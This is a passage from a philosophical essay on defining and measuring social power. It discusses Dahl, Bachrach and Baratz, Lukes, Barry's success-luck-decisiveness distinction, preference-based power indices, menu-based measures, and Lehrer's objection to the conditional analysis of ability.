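Dahl met this difficulty in his own research. He and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence on foreign policy and on taxation between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what the senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves as evidence. Dahl saw that a senator who never tried to influence anyone, but always guessed what the majority would do and voted with it, would come top of the ranking. He called this the problem of the chameleon. In principle, the formula correctly gives the chameleon no power, because the Senate would have decided the same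 way without him. But to apply the formula, a researcher needs to know what happened before the vote, and Dahl thought such evidence rarely existed.

The silent retaliatory A is a problem for the formula because she performs no act that could serve as w. Baldwin reports that Dahl, following his former student Jack Nagel, revised his definition in 1976 so that A's preferences rather than her acts lead to the change in B's behaviour. The retaliatory A then has power, since B pays because of what she prefers to do if he refuses. The revised definition allows a behavioural account to include anticipated reactions.

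Whether the behavioural account still differs from a capacity account depends on which comparison we make. We can hold A's actual preferences fixed and compare what B does with what he would do if she had no button. Then the retaliatory A has power and the peaceable A has none, assuming B knows her preferences. Or we can ask how B's conduct would change if A's preferences changed. He would pay if she were retaliatory and refuse if she were peaceable or destructive. That is true whichever of the three she actually is, so all three get the same score, as they do on a capacity account. Braham and Holler would still object that the score depends on B's preferences, but it would no longer depend on A's. A defender of the behavioural account can therefore vary A's resources or acts, but if he also varies her preferences, he gives up the claim that her actual preferences affect her power.

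### Issues that never come up

In his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. According to Baldwin's summary, Dahl counted people as influential if they successfully proposed policies in these areas, and found that different people were influential in each. Bachrach and Baratz objected in 1962 that some people exert influence by preventing proposals from being made.

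Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the objection with a case from a study of a small town, given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators had grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it traditionally decided matters by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. So they kept quiet, an example of what Bachrach and Baratz called "nondecision-making". A researcher who studied only the town's decisions would find no dispute about the schools. Bachrach and Baratz granted that nobody can observe a decision that didn't happen, but said that a researcher can observe both the grievance and the customs that keep it out of public debate.

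A behavioural account can include this case if it compares what the administrators did with what they would have done had the leaders been sympathetic or weak. Baldwin thinks Dahl's 1957 definition already covered such cases, and that Dahl's critics were in fact attacking one of the six measures he used in New Haven. The sociologist Steven Lukes, another critic, later agreed that the definition was broad enough, but complained that it was too broad to guide research.

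The account also remains distinct from a capacity account. Bachrach and Baratz say the administrators kept quiet because they realised the town's leaders "could, would, and often did" act against them. The word "would" matters because, if the leaders had been able to silence the schools but everyone had known they never would, the administrators would have had no reason to hide their grievances.

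It is less clear who has the power. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for not distinguishing issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that fail to arise because of a general bias in a community. If someone suppresses an issue, she is A, and we can ask what would have happened if she had not suppressed it. In Springdale, much of the obstacle was a shared custom of unanimity. Comparing the town with one that lacks this custom can show that the custom made a difference, but not how much power any particular person had.

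### Changing what B wants

Lukes argued in 1974 that an even more effective kind of power prevents people from having grievances. The powerful may shape the beliefs and wants of others, who then accept their position willingly, so no conflict arises. Lukes called this the third dimension of power. The other two are power in open conflicts over decisions and control of the agenda.

One of Lukes's cases was Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed none of them would lose their jobs if the air were made cleaner. If some would have, the workers may have disliked the pollution as much as anyone and put up with it to keep their wages. Their silence would then not be evidence that anyone had shaped their wants.

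To separate such cases, Lukes appealed to people's real interests, meaning what they would choose if they were relatively autonomous and, in particular, free of A's power. Baumann and Cramer say that this is circular, because we need to know whether A has power over people to find out their real interests, and vice versa.

Lukes at first held that power over people always harms their interests. In 2005 he withdrew this claim, citing seat belts, teaching and parenting, but he still held that power must benefit the person who has it. Baldwin replies that parents may bankrupt themselves to send their children to college. He prefers to define power and interests separately, as Dahl does, so that we can first establish what effect the parents had and then ask who benefited.

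Dahl's formula doesn't mention interests, so it avoids the circle. But it raises a different problem when A has shaped B's preferences. If A brought B up to enjoy giving money away, he now pays her 3 with pleasure, though she is peaceable and he knows it. Given the preferences he has, he would still pay if she had no button, so M is 0. But if we compare this with what he would do had she not brought him up that way, he might not pay, in which case M is 1. So a behavioural account can include the shaping of preferences only if it stops taking B's preferences as given.

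The account would still differ from a capacity account, because it would not attribute power to someone merely for being able to shape B's wants if they left those wants alone. But the comparison is much harder to make than in the case of Jones, where the professor could have kept quiet. Somebody had to bring B up, so how much A changed him depends on which other upbringing we compare with the one she gave him.

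## Getting what one wants, and luck

People mostly want power to get other things they want. One might therefore say that an agent is powerful to the extent that outcomes match her actual preferences. This is simpler than the behavioural account, because we need to know only what she wants and what happens, not whose behaviour she changed.

In the button example, the retaliatory A gets the outcome she likes best, in which B pays and she doesn't press the button. The peaceable A and the destructive A each get their third choice out of four. This ranking looks sensible, but a fourth A, who doesn't care about money and wants only that nobody gets hurt, would score as high as the retaliatory A. B refuses to pay her, she doesn't press, and she has everything she wants. She would score just as high if someone took her button away. B also gets his favourite outcome when he faces the peaceable A,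 since he keeps his money and comes to no harm, although she could make him lose 10 whenever she liked.

This measure also misses power that doesn't help its holder get what he wants. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, give the example of a judge who sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt. The judge's own wants should have nothing to do with the decision. It would be strange to say that he loses power over defendants when he comes to dislike the sentences he passes.

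### Success, luck and decisiveness

In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry published an article asking whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He called an agent's probability of getting what she wants her success, and divided it into two parts. Her luck is the probability that she gets what she wants without trying. Her decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. So:

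success = luck + decisiveness

The fourth A's success is all luck, since she would be just as satisfied if she had no button and made no effort.

Suppose three people vote on a motion by majority rule, and one of them wants it to pass. The other two vote yes or no at random. If she stays home and they split, a coin toss decides the outcome.

| The other two | Probability | Chance of passing if she stays at home | Chance of passing if she votes yes |
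|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote yes | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| They split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both vote no | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Her success is 0.75, her luck is 0.5 and her decisiveness is 0.25. The figures are the same if she opposes the motion.

Yet her Penrose–Banzhaf index, the probability that she casts the deciding vote, is 0.5. Barry's figure is half as large because he compares voting with staying at home. If she stayed at home and the others split, the coin would still give her the result she wanted half the time. The Penrose–Banzhaf index in effect compares voting yes with voting no. The motion passes with probability 0.75 if she votes yes and 0.25 if she votes no, a difference of 0.5.

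Barry's decisiveness therefore depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. If a tie defeats the motion, a supporter's luck falls to 0.25 and her decisiveness rises to 0.5. An opponent has luck of 0.75 and decisiveness of 0, because any motion that fails when she votes no would also fail without her. The supporter and the opponent have the same vote under the same rule, so their decisiveness differs only because they want different outcomes.

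Later writers changed the meaning of "luck". *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) keeps Barry's equation but calls a voter lucky when she gets the result she voted for and her vote was not crucial to it. In the three-voter case, with the coin, this happens when both of the others agree with her, so her luck is 0.25 and her decisiveness is 0.5. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012) point out in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction* that this is not what Barry meant. Their example of getting what one wants without trying is a man who would like to be rich and lies on a beach until a seagull drops a diamond in his lap. They also accuse Barry of inconsistency, because he first defined decisiveness as success minus luck and later used the word to mean having a crucial vote. The three-voter case supports them, since decisiveness is 0.25 under the first meaning and 0.5 under the second.

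Penrose found that when everyone votes at random, a voter's chance of casting a crucial vote is twice the amount by which her chance of getting the result she wants exceeds one half. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. Some theorists have concluded from Penrose's result that getting what one wants and casting a crucial vote are virtually the same thing, but if the three voters always agree, each gets what she wants every time and none ever casts a crucial vote.

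Barry said that an actor has more power the wider the range of other people's unfavourable preferences against which he can still make the difference. He distinguished this from being decisive in a single situation. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the point with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often. That makes Mexico luckier, but no better than before at overcoming American opposition.

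### Systematic luck

It is hard to say where the retaliatory A fits in Barry's scheme. B pays her although she never presses the button and need not say anything. If trying means doing something, she gets her 3 without trying, and the payment is luck, like the diamond. But B pays out of fear of what A would do, whereas the seagull did not drop the diamond out of fear of the man on the beach.

In the 1990s the political scientist Keith Dowding, building on Barry's work, argued that some groups are systematically lucky. They regularly get what they want without having to act, because of their position in society. His main example was the owners of capital. Governments have to win elections within a few years, and a move towards socialism would be costly in the short run, so no government attempts it and the owners don't need to intervene. He made a similar argument about property developers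 in towns where most residents also want growth.

Dowding warned against what he called the blame fallacy, the assumption that if some people are powerless, somebody powerful must be stopping them. A large group may fail to organise simply because each member would rather leave the work to the others. Lukes and Haglund agree that one has to show that power is at work, not just assume it.

Dowding did not deny that capitalists might be powerful as well as lucky. He said the difference would show when someone challenged their interests, because only powerful people could respond. He also granted that politicians may leave business alone partly because they fear that businessmen would otherwise intervene. This is a large concession, because if fear of a response protects capitalists, they are in the position of the retaliatory A and are getting what they want through an ability they have not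 needed to use.

Barry himself objected to Dowding's use of the idea. Lukes and Haglund cite Barry for the point that capitalists can constrain politicians by going about their ordinary business. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on the economy, and the economy depends on what investors do. Investors need not be trying to influence the government, or even thinking about it. A minister who expects high taxes to make investors put their money elsewhere has a reason to keep taxes low.

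The developers' good fortune in this case is luck, because if they lost all their money and influence, the residents would still want growth and would presumably still vote for it. But at least some of the investors' good fortune is power, because if they could not withhold or move their money, the minister would lose one of her reasons for keeping taxes low. Both tests are like asking what B would do if A had no button.

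A single investor may still be merely lucky, since no government will change its budget to keep one modest fortune in the country. *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, the title of Dowding's later reply to commentators, would describe such an investor fairly. That distinction would also explain why the two sides disagree so easily, since one may be considering each capitalist separately and the other all capitalists together.

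Lukes and Haglund also want to reclassify much of the bad luck of the powerless. Workers in the United States may find it hard to form unions because of ordinary problems of organisation, but the law also protects them poorly against dismissal, and companies can often outlast them in a dispute. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining forces with black workers against the mining companies. In each case the workers did fail to organise, but an explanation that stops there leaves out some of the reasons why.

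Lukes and Haglund also object that "luck" explains nothing. Saying that capitalists are lucky to be capitalists leaves out how their position came about and what maintains it. Scandinavian countries, with their long social democratic histories, distribute income and welfare very differently from other capitalist countries. Lukes and Haglund take this to show that the distribution of power is a political choice, not fate.

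The Scandinavian comparison shows that capitalism alone does not determine how well capitalists do, but not that capitalists in less equal countries brought about the arrangements that favour them. Some may have inherited institutions that other people built for other reasons, and people can be lucky in the political institutions they inherit. Lukes and Haglund are more convincing when they can point to something the powerful do, or would do, that affects everyone else.

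### Averaging the luck away

A theorist could also try to remove luck by averaging over many possible situations. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt did this in the 1990s with their strategic power index. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) later defended the index in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, and illustrated it with a former European Union procedure in which the European Commission proposed a law and each member government could veto it. With five governments, the usual indices give all six players an equal share of the power, because any of them can stop the law. But the Commission also decides the content of the law, which seems to give it some extra power.

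To calculate the index, we place policies along a line and give each player an ideal point, the policy it would like best. We then solve the game for one arrangement of ideal points and one existing policy, and measure how far the result is from each player's ideal point. A government whose ideal point happens to lie near the Commission's will do well. That is luck, because a government at the far end of the line has exactly the same veto. So we repeat the calculation for every possible arrangement and find each player's average distance from the result, D. We also find the average distance, E, for an outsider whose ideal point varies over the same range but who has no say. The player's power is:

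(E − D) / E

A player who always gets her ideal point scores 1, and a player who does no better than the outsider scores 0.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg apply this to a game with the same winning combinations as the company whose shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 of the votes. Suppose the largest shareholder can make a final offer to either of the others, and they cannot unite against her. Neither can hold out for a concession, because she would turn to the other. In Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's version of the game she always gets her ideal point, so the three score 1, 0 and 0. Their Penrose–Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, because each of the smaller shareholders has a vote that could be crucial.

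Napel and Widgrén objected that the index measures average success rather than power. In one of their examples, three players vote by majority on three possible policies, −1, 0 and 1. The existing policy is 0, and the first player always wants 0. The other two are equally likely to want any of the three. The policy changes only if both of them want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two cases out of nine. On average, the result is 2/9 away from what the first player wants and 4/9 away from what each of the others wants, so she looks like the most powerful of the three. But the result would be the same in all nine cases if she had no vote and the existing policy stayed in place unless both of the others wanted the same change.

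Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that this misuses the index. They say we should assume that we know nothing about anyone's preferences or the existing policy, and treat every combination as equally likely. The example then has 81 cases instead of nine, and the first player no longer has the advantage of always wanting the existing policy. They concede that the fewer cases we allow, the more the index becomes a measure of success. They also say that if we know as much about preferences as in Napel and Widgrén's example, reading the index as a measure of power is meaningless.

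This answers the objection, but they give up a good deal, because the index no longer depends on what the players actually want, only on what they might want. Felsenthal and Machover proved that if proposals arise at random, and nobody chooses them strategically, the index is the Penrose–Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant. When there are only two possible results, the constant is 1. We can check this with the three voters. If we count the wrong result as a distance of 1, a voter's average distance is 0.25 and an outsider's is 0.5, and (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5, which is the probability of casting the deciding vote. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg point out, fairly, that proposals are not usually random, and that their index captures the advantage of choosing them. But that advantage comes from the rules and from the strategic behaviour of players with all sorts of preferences. Leaving out the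 players' real preferences also fits poorly with their claim that the same index can measure actual power, since that would require putting those preferences back in.

Their other defence is that there is no single correct definition of power, and that a definition should suit the question someone is asking. A country deciding whether to accept a voting rule may care more about how often it will get its way than about how often its vote will be crucial. *Success versus decisiveness* illustrates this with a committee that needs unanimity. If three members vote at random, each has a crucial vote a quarter of the time, whether she votes yes or no. But a member who votes yes gets her way only a quarter of the time, while a member who votes no always gets her way. Someone who mainly fears unwelcome changes therefore has good reason to like this rule. This is a good argument for measuring success,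 but it gives us no reason to call success power.

### Wanting less

Averaging also avoids a problem that Isaiah Berlin found in his own account of freedom. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He later realised that on this view a person could become free by ceasing to want whatever others denied him. A prisoner who no longer wanted to leave his cell would be as free as someone who was not in prison. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, and not only on whether he wants to take them.

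The same thing happens if we measure power by satisfied preferences. Suppose the peaceable A stops wanting money that B will never give her. She becomes the fourth A, and the outcome rises from her third choice to her first. Yet B behaves exactly as he did before, and she has the same button. Likewise, a dictator who has everything he wants does not become less powerful when he starts wanting to live for ever.

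Lukes and Haglund mention the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. They think that other people's power can produce such wants, for example through censorship, though they note that Jon Elster, who wrote a book about sour grapes, disagrees. If they are right, a censor who taught his subjects to want only what he allowed them would make them more powerful on this measure. But the objection doesn't depend on who is right about the cause, because a prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave is still locked in, whether he talked himself out of it or his jailer did.

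Actual preferences alone therefore cannot determine how much power an agent has. The fourth A wants and gets the same thing whether or not she has her button, but only the button would have let her harm B if her wishes had been different.

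## What an agent would get if it wanted something else

Some theorists define power by asking whether the outcome would change if an agent's wishes were different. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed power this way in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972). In the simplest form of his analysis, an agent has power over an issue with two possible outcomes if she would get whichever one she wanted. Someone who wants rain and gets it has no power over the weather, because it would have rained even if she had wanted sunshine.

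On this analysis, every version of A has power over whether B suffers harm. The peaceable A and the A who wants only that nobody gets hurt both leave the button alone, but either would press it if she wanted B to suffer. If someone took the button away, both would lose this power, though neither would be less satisfied.

The analysis gives a stranger result for the payment. The peaceable A wants B to pay and he doesn't, so she has no power over whether he pays. The retaliatory A does get her money. But if she came to dislike receiving it and still wanted to punish refusals, B would pay anyway, because he cares only about when she would press the button, and she would press it if he refused. On a strict reading of Goldman's condition, she therefore has no power over the payment either, since B would pay whether or not she wanted him to.

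Keith Dowding, who wrote about systematic luck, also defined power by comparing possible worlds, but he varied the other actors' preferences. On his definition, which Lukes and Haglund quote, an agent's power is her probability of getting what she wants, if she acts, in all the possible worlds that are like ours "with the exception of the preferences of all other actors". Dowding wanted to separate power from the luck of being among people who want the same things. If those people change their minds, the agent's luck changes but her power stays the same, because the definition already covers everything they might want. The shareholder whose two colleagues are sisters who always vote alike still has some power on this definition, because the sisters disagree in some possible worlds.

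But Dowding's definition keeps the agent's own preferences fixed, so it works poorly for people who want very little. In the earlier example, A wants only that nobody gets hurt. Nobody gets hurt unless she presses the button, so she gets what she wants in all of Dowding's worlds, whatever B prefers. She would also get it in all of them without the button. Goldman's condition, unlike Dowding's, distinguishes the two cases, which is a good reason to vary the agent's own wishes if we want to know what the button adds.

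### Whether unwillingness takes an ability away

Goldman's condition mentions the agent's wants, but only hypothetical ones. Braham and Holler think that her actual wants have no place in a measure of her power, and they defend this in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, which is also a chapter of Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004). They call their conclusion the "core theorem" of measuring power, though they admit that it is not a theorem in the formal sense. The argument goes roughly like this:

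1. Power is a generic ability, Morriss's term for a capacity to do things that have an effect. A player has it if she has a strategy that would make a difference to the outcome in some circumstances.
2. Not wanting to do something does not make a person unable to do it.
3. We don't normally apply the word "ability" to wants. People are able or unable to do things, not to want them.
4. An ability exists whether or not anyone exercises it.
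5. So a measure of a player's power must not refer to her own preferences about using it.

Robinson Crusoe illustrates the point about unwillingness. On his island he has a laptop with *Treasure Island* and a film of a Wagner opera on it, and he always prefers to read. He can still watch the opera, since the laptop works and he knows how to use it. In support of the last premise, Braham and Holler point out that the American Congress can override a presidential veto by a two-thirds majority, and would still have this power if no president ever vetoed anything.

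Braham and Holler object mainly to a group of measures that ignore any vote a rational player would not cast. In one of their examples, with numbers added here, a committee of seven needs five votes to replace an existing policy. On a line, the existing policy is at 0, the proposal is at 6, and the members' favourite policies are at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9. The members at 1 and 2 prefer the existing policy, the member at 3 is indifferent, and the other four prefer the proposal. If the member at 3 supports the proposal, it passes with exactly five votes, and any of the five could defeat it by changing sides. Some theorists would count only the member at 3 as having this power, because the other four would be acting against their own wishes. Braham and Holler compare the four to Bruno, a boy in a Lewis Carroll novel who explains that he can learn more if he likes, "but I can't if I don't like!"

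I think they are right about the committee and about Robinson, but their argument supports less than they conclude. In a footnote, they set aside whether a player's power depends on what the other players want. Yet they also conclude that power resides only in the game form, which doesn't include anyone's preferences. The premises about a player's own unwillingness don't show that other people's preferences are irrelevant to what she can do.

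Napel and Widgrén object here that what a player can choose between may depend on how others respond to her wishes, as it did for Gaddafi. They give another example, of a couple on a first date in a restaurant. Whether the man can choose between going home and having another drink at the woman's flat depends on whether she invites him, and that may depend on what she expects him to do there. They say Robinson is a bad example because nobody on his island is responding to him.

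Napel and Widgrén also argue that measuring power takes more than finding out who has some. For example, plutonium and the radioactive xenon that hospitals use to examine lungs can both cause cancer, but xenon is much less dangerous. A measure therefore has to combine many situations, and they would give more weight to likely situations and none to those that rational players would never reach. But the weights don't have to come from the preferences of the person whose power we are measuring. We can rank plutonium above xenon without knowing whether anyone intends to swallow either, and the Penrose–Banzhaf index weights every combination of votes equally, whatever the voters prefer. Napel and Widgrén find it suspicious that engineers use the same formula to rate the parts of a machine by how much its working depends on them. A defender of the index could reply that a fuse and a voter can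 be critical in the same way. A better objection is that fuses, unlike voters, don't change their behaviour because of what they expect from each other.

Their remaining reply is that there is no sharp line between phobias and strong aversions, and they give the example of two equally good ice hockey players. One is often tired on Saturdays because he spends Friday nights in a bar, and the other is distracted on Wednesdays because he has been looking after his children. Their coach knows this and gives each more time on the ice on his better day. Each player's ability to help the team on a given night therefore depends partly on how he likes to spend his time, or on his wish to avoid an argument with his wife. Braham and Holler could accept all of this. A tired player has less ability on Saturday, whatever made him tired, so a measure of his ability that night can take account of his tiredness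 without including the preference that led to it.

Braham and Holler (2005) replied in *Power and Preferences Again*. Basteck and Lojkine, who later reviewed the exchange, describe the reply's main argument as semantic, a claim about what "power" means. On that view, Gaddafi's change of mind altered what other governments chose to sell him but not what he was able to do, because he could not force anyone to sell him engineering parts either before or after it.

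This is consistent, and it applies to the button. A can harm B or spare him, but no version of A can force him to pay. Yet most people would say that Gaddafi could buy things afterwards that he could not buy before. If we don't call this a change in his power, we need another word for it, and for whatever the retaliatory A has that makes her richer than the peaceable one.

### How far the outcome moves

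A few years before this exchange, Napel and Widgrén (2002) proposed in *Strategic Power Revisited* that an agent's power be measured by how sensitive the outcome is to her. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have occurred if she had acted differently or wanted something different. When they vary her wants, they ask whether she could alter the outcome if she wanted to, and whether the change in the outcome would match the change in what she wants.

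Suppose three people vote by majority on a policy between 0 and 1, and each prefers policies closer to their own favourite. The middle favourite wins, because a majority would reject a move away from it in either direction. Let the second and third voters' favourites be 0.4 and 0.7. If the first voter's favourite is λ and the outcome is x, her power is the derivative dx/dλ, the rate at which the outcome changes as her favourite changes.

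| First voter's favourite | Outcome | Effect of a small change in her favourite | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | None | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The outcome moves by the same amount | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | None | 0 |

These figures describe one vote at a time. To judge the voting rule before anyone knows what the voters want, Napel and Widgrén average them over all the preferences the voters might have. If the three voters' favourite policies are independent and have the same distribution, each voter is in the middle a third of the time, so each has an expected power of 1/3. The same method gives the Penrose–Banzhaf index if we vary a yes-or-no vote instead of a favourite policy and everyone votes at random.

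This measure avoids the confusion of power with success that Napel and Widgrén found in the strategic power index. A voter whose favourite is 0.4 might be happy with an outcome of 0.4, but she has no power over it if it would stay at 0.4 when her preference changed. Still, Braham and Holler's complaint partly applies to the figures in the table. The first voter has the same vote and faces the same two colleagues in every row, yet her power rises from 0 to 1 because she has become more moderate. The voter at 0.2 could get a policy of 0.6 if she wanted it. She scores 0 only because the derivative measures the effect of small changes in her preference, and it would take a larger change to move the outcome.

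In the button example, small changes in A's preferences don't affect what A or B does. If the peaceable A disliked pressing a little less, or the retaliatory A enjoyed it a little less, both players would act as before. All three versions of A therefore score 0, including the one who collects 3. Napel and Widgrén also allow a version of the measure that varies A's action and keeps B's fixed. All three again score the same, because each could make B lose 10 by pressing or spare him the loss by refraining.

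In the later exchange, Napel and Widgrén are wary of counting actions of this kind. If B refused to pay because he knew that A was peaceable, she could harm him only by a surprise move, which he would have tried to prevent if he had expected it. They think it is often a mistake to base a measure of power on surprises. That seems right for predicting what will happen. But B would lose 10 whether or not he expected the press, and it would be odd to say that A lacked the power to harm him because B had not seen it coming.

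### Menus and welfare

Larger changes of preference lead back to the menus of Basteck and Lojkine. In symbols, let f(p, q) be the outcome when agent i has preferences p and the others have preferences q. Agent i's menu, given q, is the set

M(q) = {f(p, q) : p is any preference that i might have}

In the vote on a policy between 0 and 1, the first voter's menu contains every policy from 0.4 to 0.7, whatever her own favourite is, so she no longer gains power by becoming more moderate. But her power depends on her colleagues' favourites, since the menu would shrink to a single policy if both colleagues had the same one.

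This is a sensible compromise. Basteck and Lojkine think it keeps what was right in Braham and Holler's view, that power is a potential, while also taking account of the real people who stand in an agent's way. Felsenthal and Machover had worried that anyone who tries to include all the real influences on a vote will end up asking who does get what instead of who can get what. Varying the agent's own preferences prevents this. When a vote has only two possible results, an agent's menu has two outcomes if her vote is decisive and one if it isn't, so its average size is one plus her probability of being decisive. For the shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the average sizes are 1.75, 1.25 and 1.25 if the others vote at random. If the first two are the sisters who always agree, the third shareholder's menu has exactly one outcome.

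Basteck and Lojkine call an agent's influence over outcomes that matter to her "freedom", and her influence over outcomes that matter to others "power over others". Suppose three people choose from three objects in a fixed order, and the second person likes *a* best, then *b*, then *c*. The first person can take any of the three, so her menu for herself has three items. But the second person gets *b* if she takes *a*, and *a* if she takes anything else. Her menu for him has only two items, so she has less power over what he gets than over what she gets.

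Their main theorem covers only procedures in which reporting one's true preferences is always best, whatever the others report. Replacing one such procedure with another leaves an agent at least as well off, whatever she and the others want, if and only if her new menu always contains everything on the old one.

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a procedure has this honesty property exactly when every agent always gets the best item on her menu. Adding items to a menu cannot make its best item worse, so an agent whose menu grows is never worse off. But if the new menu lacks an outcome that was on the old one, an agent who preferred that outcome to all others would be worse off, because only the old procedure would have given it to her. One procedure is therefore better than another for some people, and worse for none, exactly when it gives some people larger menus and nobody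 a smaller one.

The second half of the proof assumes that the agent might rank any of the outcomes first, so even this result depends on which preferences she could have. Basteck and Lojkine show why they need the assumption. Suppose the agent might rank *a* or *b* first but always ranks *c* last. A procedure that gives her whichever of *a* and *b* she prefers is better for her than one that always gives her *c*, even though the first procedure's menu doesn't contain *c*.

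The theorem compares procedures across all the preferences people might have. It doesn't imply that someone with a larger menu is happier, since a voter who agrees with everyone else may be content with a menu of one. It also doesn't determine how to divide freedom between people. Basteck and Lojkine study rules for assigning objects that waste nothing and that no group can exploit by misreporting its preferences. With four or more people, no such rule has both of two attractive features.

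One rule gives each person an object to start with and lets them swap in circles. Each person can then choose freely among all the objects if the others have certain wishes. But in some cases, one person could also make another end up with any of the objects by changing their own wishes. If people instead choose in a fixed order, nobody can shift anyone else between more than two objects, but the order determines in advance who has more freedom.

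### Two outcomes or three

The restriction to procedures that reward honesty matters because it lets us vary an agent's preferences while keeping the others' behaviour fixed. In such a procedure, the others have no reason to change their reports when they learn what she wants. Gaddafi's suppliers did have reason to change their behaviour, and so does B. Basteck and Lojkine say they would like to see the approach extended to cases in which other people adapt, but they leave that for later work.

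The button game shows what difference such an extension makes. Suppose B has refused to pay and will not change his mind. As we vary A's preferences, she either presses the button or doesn't, so her menu has two outcomes. If B instead knows A's preferences and responds to them, there are four possibilities.

| When A would prefer to press | What B does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Refuses | No payment and no harm |
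| Always | Refuses | No payment, and B suffers harm |
| Only after a refusal | Pays | Payment and no harm |
| Only after a payment | Refuses | No payment and no harm |

The menu now has three outcomes. It is the same for every version of A, because we find it by going through all the preferences she might have. It lacks only the outcome in which B pays and is harmed anyway, since he never pays an A who would press afterwards.

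So the payment is on the peaceable A's menu, but she doesn't get it, even though she already prefers "payment and no harm" to every other outcome. That could never happen in the procedures that Basteck and Lojkine study, where an agent gets the item she most prefers on her menu. In the button game, the peaceable A would get the payment only if she came to want B to suffer when he refuses. Napel and Widgrén's two questions therefore have different answers here. A change in her wishes could alter the outcome, but the change in the outcome would not match the change in her wishes, since she would come to want revenge and would receive money.

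One reason to count the payment as within the peaceable A's power is that, if she had a taste for retaliation, she would get the money because of her button. An A with that taste but no button would get nothing. If the payment is part of the retaliatory A's power, and power should not depend on its holder's tastes, we seem to have to count it as part of the peaceable A's power too.

Braham and Holler's point that unwillingness is not inability is not enough to defend this. It shows that the peaceable A has the power to harm B, but B decides whether to pay by predicting what she will do. If he knows her well enough not to expect retaliation, being able to retaliate does not enable her to make him expect it.

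Gilabert's definition leads to the same conclusion because it includes the word "voluntarily", and most people cannot acquire a taste for revenge simply by deciding to. Perhaps A could acquire one slowly, by brooding for a year on everything B has done to her, and B might notice the change and start to pay. Goldman's analysis raised a similar question. *Power, time, and cost*, Goldman's reply to Braybrooke, reports Braybrooke's objection that the analysis gave Richard Nixon the power, in 1940, to nominate Warren Burger for Chief Justice in 1970. It might also give a twelve-year-old boy the power to hit the first home run of a baseball season many years away. Braybrooke thought that such people have at most the ability to acquire the power.

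His distinction fits the peaceable A. If a year of brooding would make her willing to retaliate, she has an ability to acquire power over the payment. If nothing she could do would change her, she lacks even that ability. How much the distinction matters depends on how long the change would take. If B is moving away next month, he can ignore a change that would take A a year, but not one that would take her an hour.

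The menu of three outcomes is still useful because it shows what owning the button makes available to any owner. Someone deciding whether to let A leave the button to an heir of unknown character should consider all three. The menu of two outcomes is better for assessing what this particular A can do today, because she can harm B or spare him, but he is not going to pay her.

### Agents that cannot want otherwise

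So far we have assumed that A could at least want to press the button, but this may not be true of the gentle owner of the destructive device. Suppose she could not bring herself to set it off under any circumstances.

Goldman's condition resembles the conditional analysis of ability, an old philosophical account of what it means to be able to do something. G. E. Moore suggested in his *Ethics* (1912) that when we say a person could have done something, we often mean only that she would have done it if she had chosen to. The gentle owner meets this condition because the device would explode if she chose to set it off.

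In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a counterexample. Someone offers a man a bowl of small red sweets. The man has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, and he cannot choose to take one. It may still be true that he would take one if he chose to, since his arms work normally. So he meets the condition even though he is unable to take a sweet. The condition fails here because it leaves out whether he can make the choice.

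If Lehrer is right, the gentle owner may be unable to set off her device, even though it would explode if she chose. On this view, ability depends on whether a person can make the choice, so it makes no difference that she is glad of her aversion while the man with the sweets may wish he could overcome his.

The obvious repair is to say that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she chose to and is also able to choose it, but this leaves "able to choose" unexplained. If we explain it by saying that she would choose the action if she chose to choose it, the same counterexample applies again, because she may be unable to choose to choose it.

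Braham and Holler deal with the problem by changing the game form. They say that if a phobia makes it impossible for someone to choose an action, the action was never one of that person's strategies, and we should delete it. A Robinson who cannot watch Wagner because the music calls up unbearable memories of his father is then playing a different game from a Robinson who finds Wagner boring, and has less power. This fits Lehrer's judgement about the sweets, but it seems to conflict with Braham and Holler's earlier claim that even if such a complex made it inevitable that Robinson would not watch, there would be no reason to call him unable. Perhaps they mean that one complex is worse than the other. If so, they need to say how bad a complex has to be before we delete the action, which is the question Napel and Widgrén pressed.

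The gentle owner is in some ways like Morriss's swimmer in the desert, who has the ability to swim but no water to do it in. The owner has a working device and knows how to use it, and lacks only the capacity to choose to. A head injury or a bereavement might remove her aversion overnight, and she would then be as dangerous as anyone else with such a device. A neighbour who lost the same aversion but had no device would have to build one first. So even if the owner cannot set off her device today, she differs from the neighbour in a way that people living nearby may reasonably care about.

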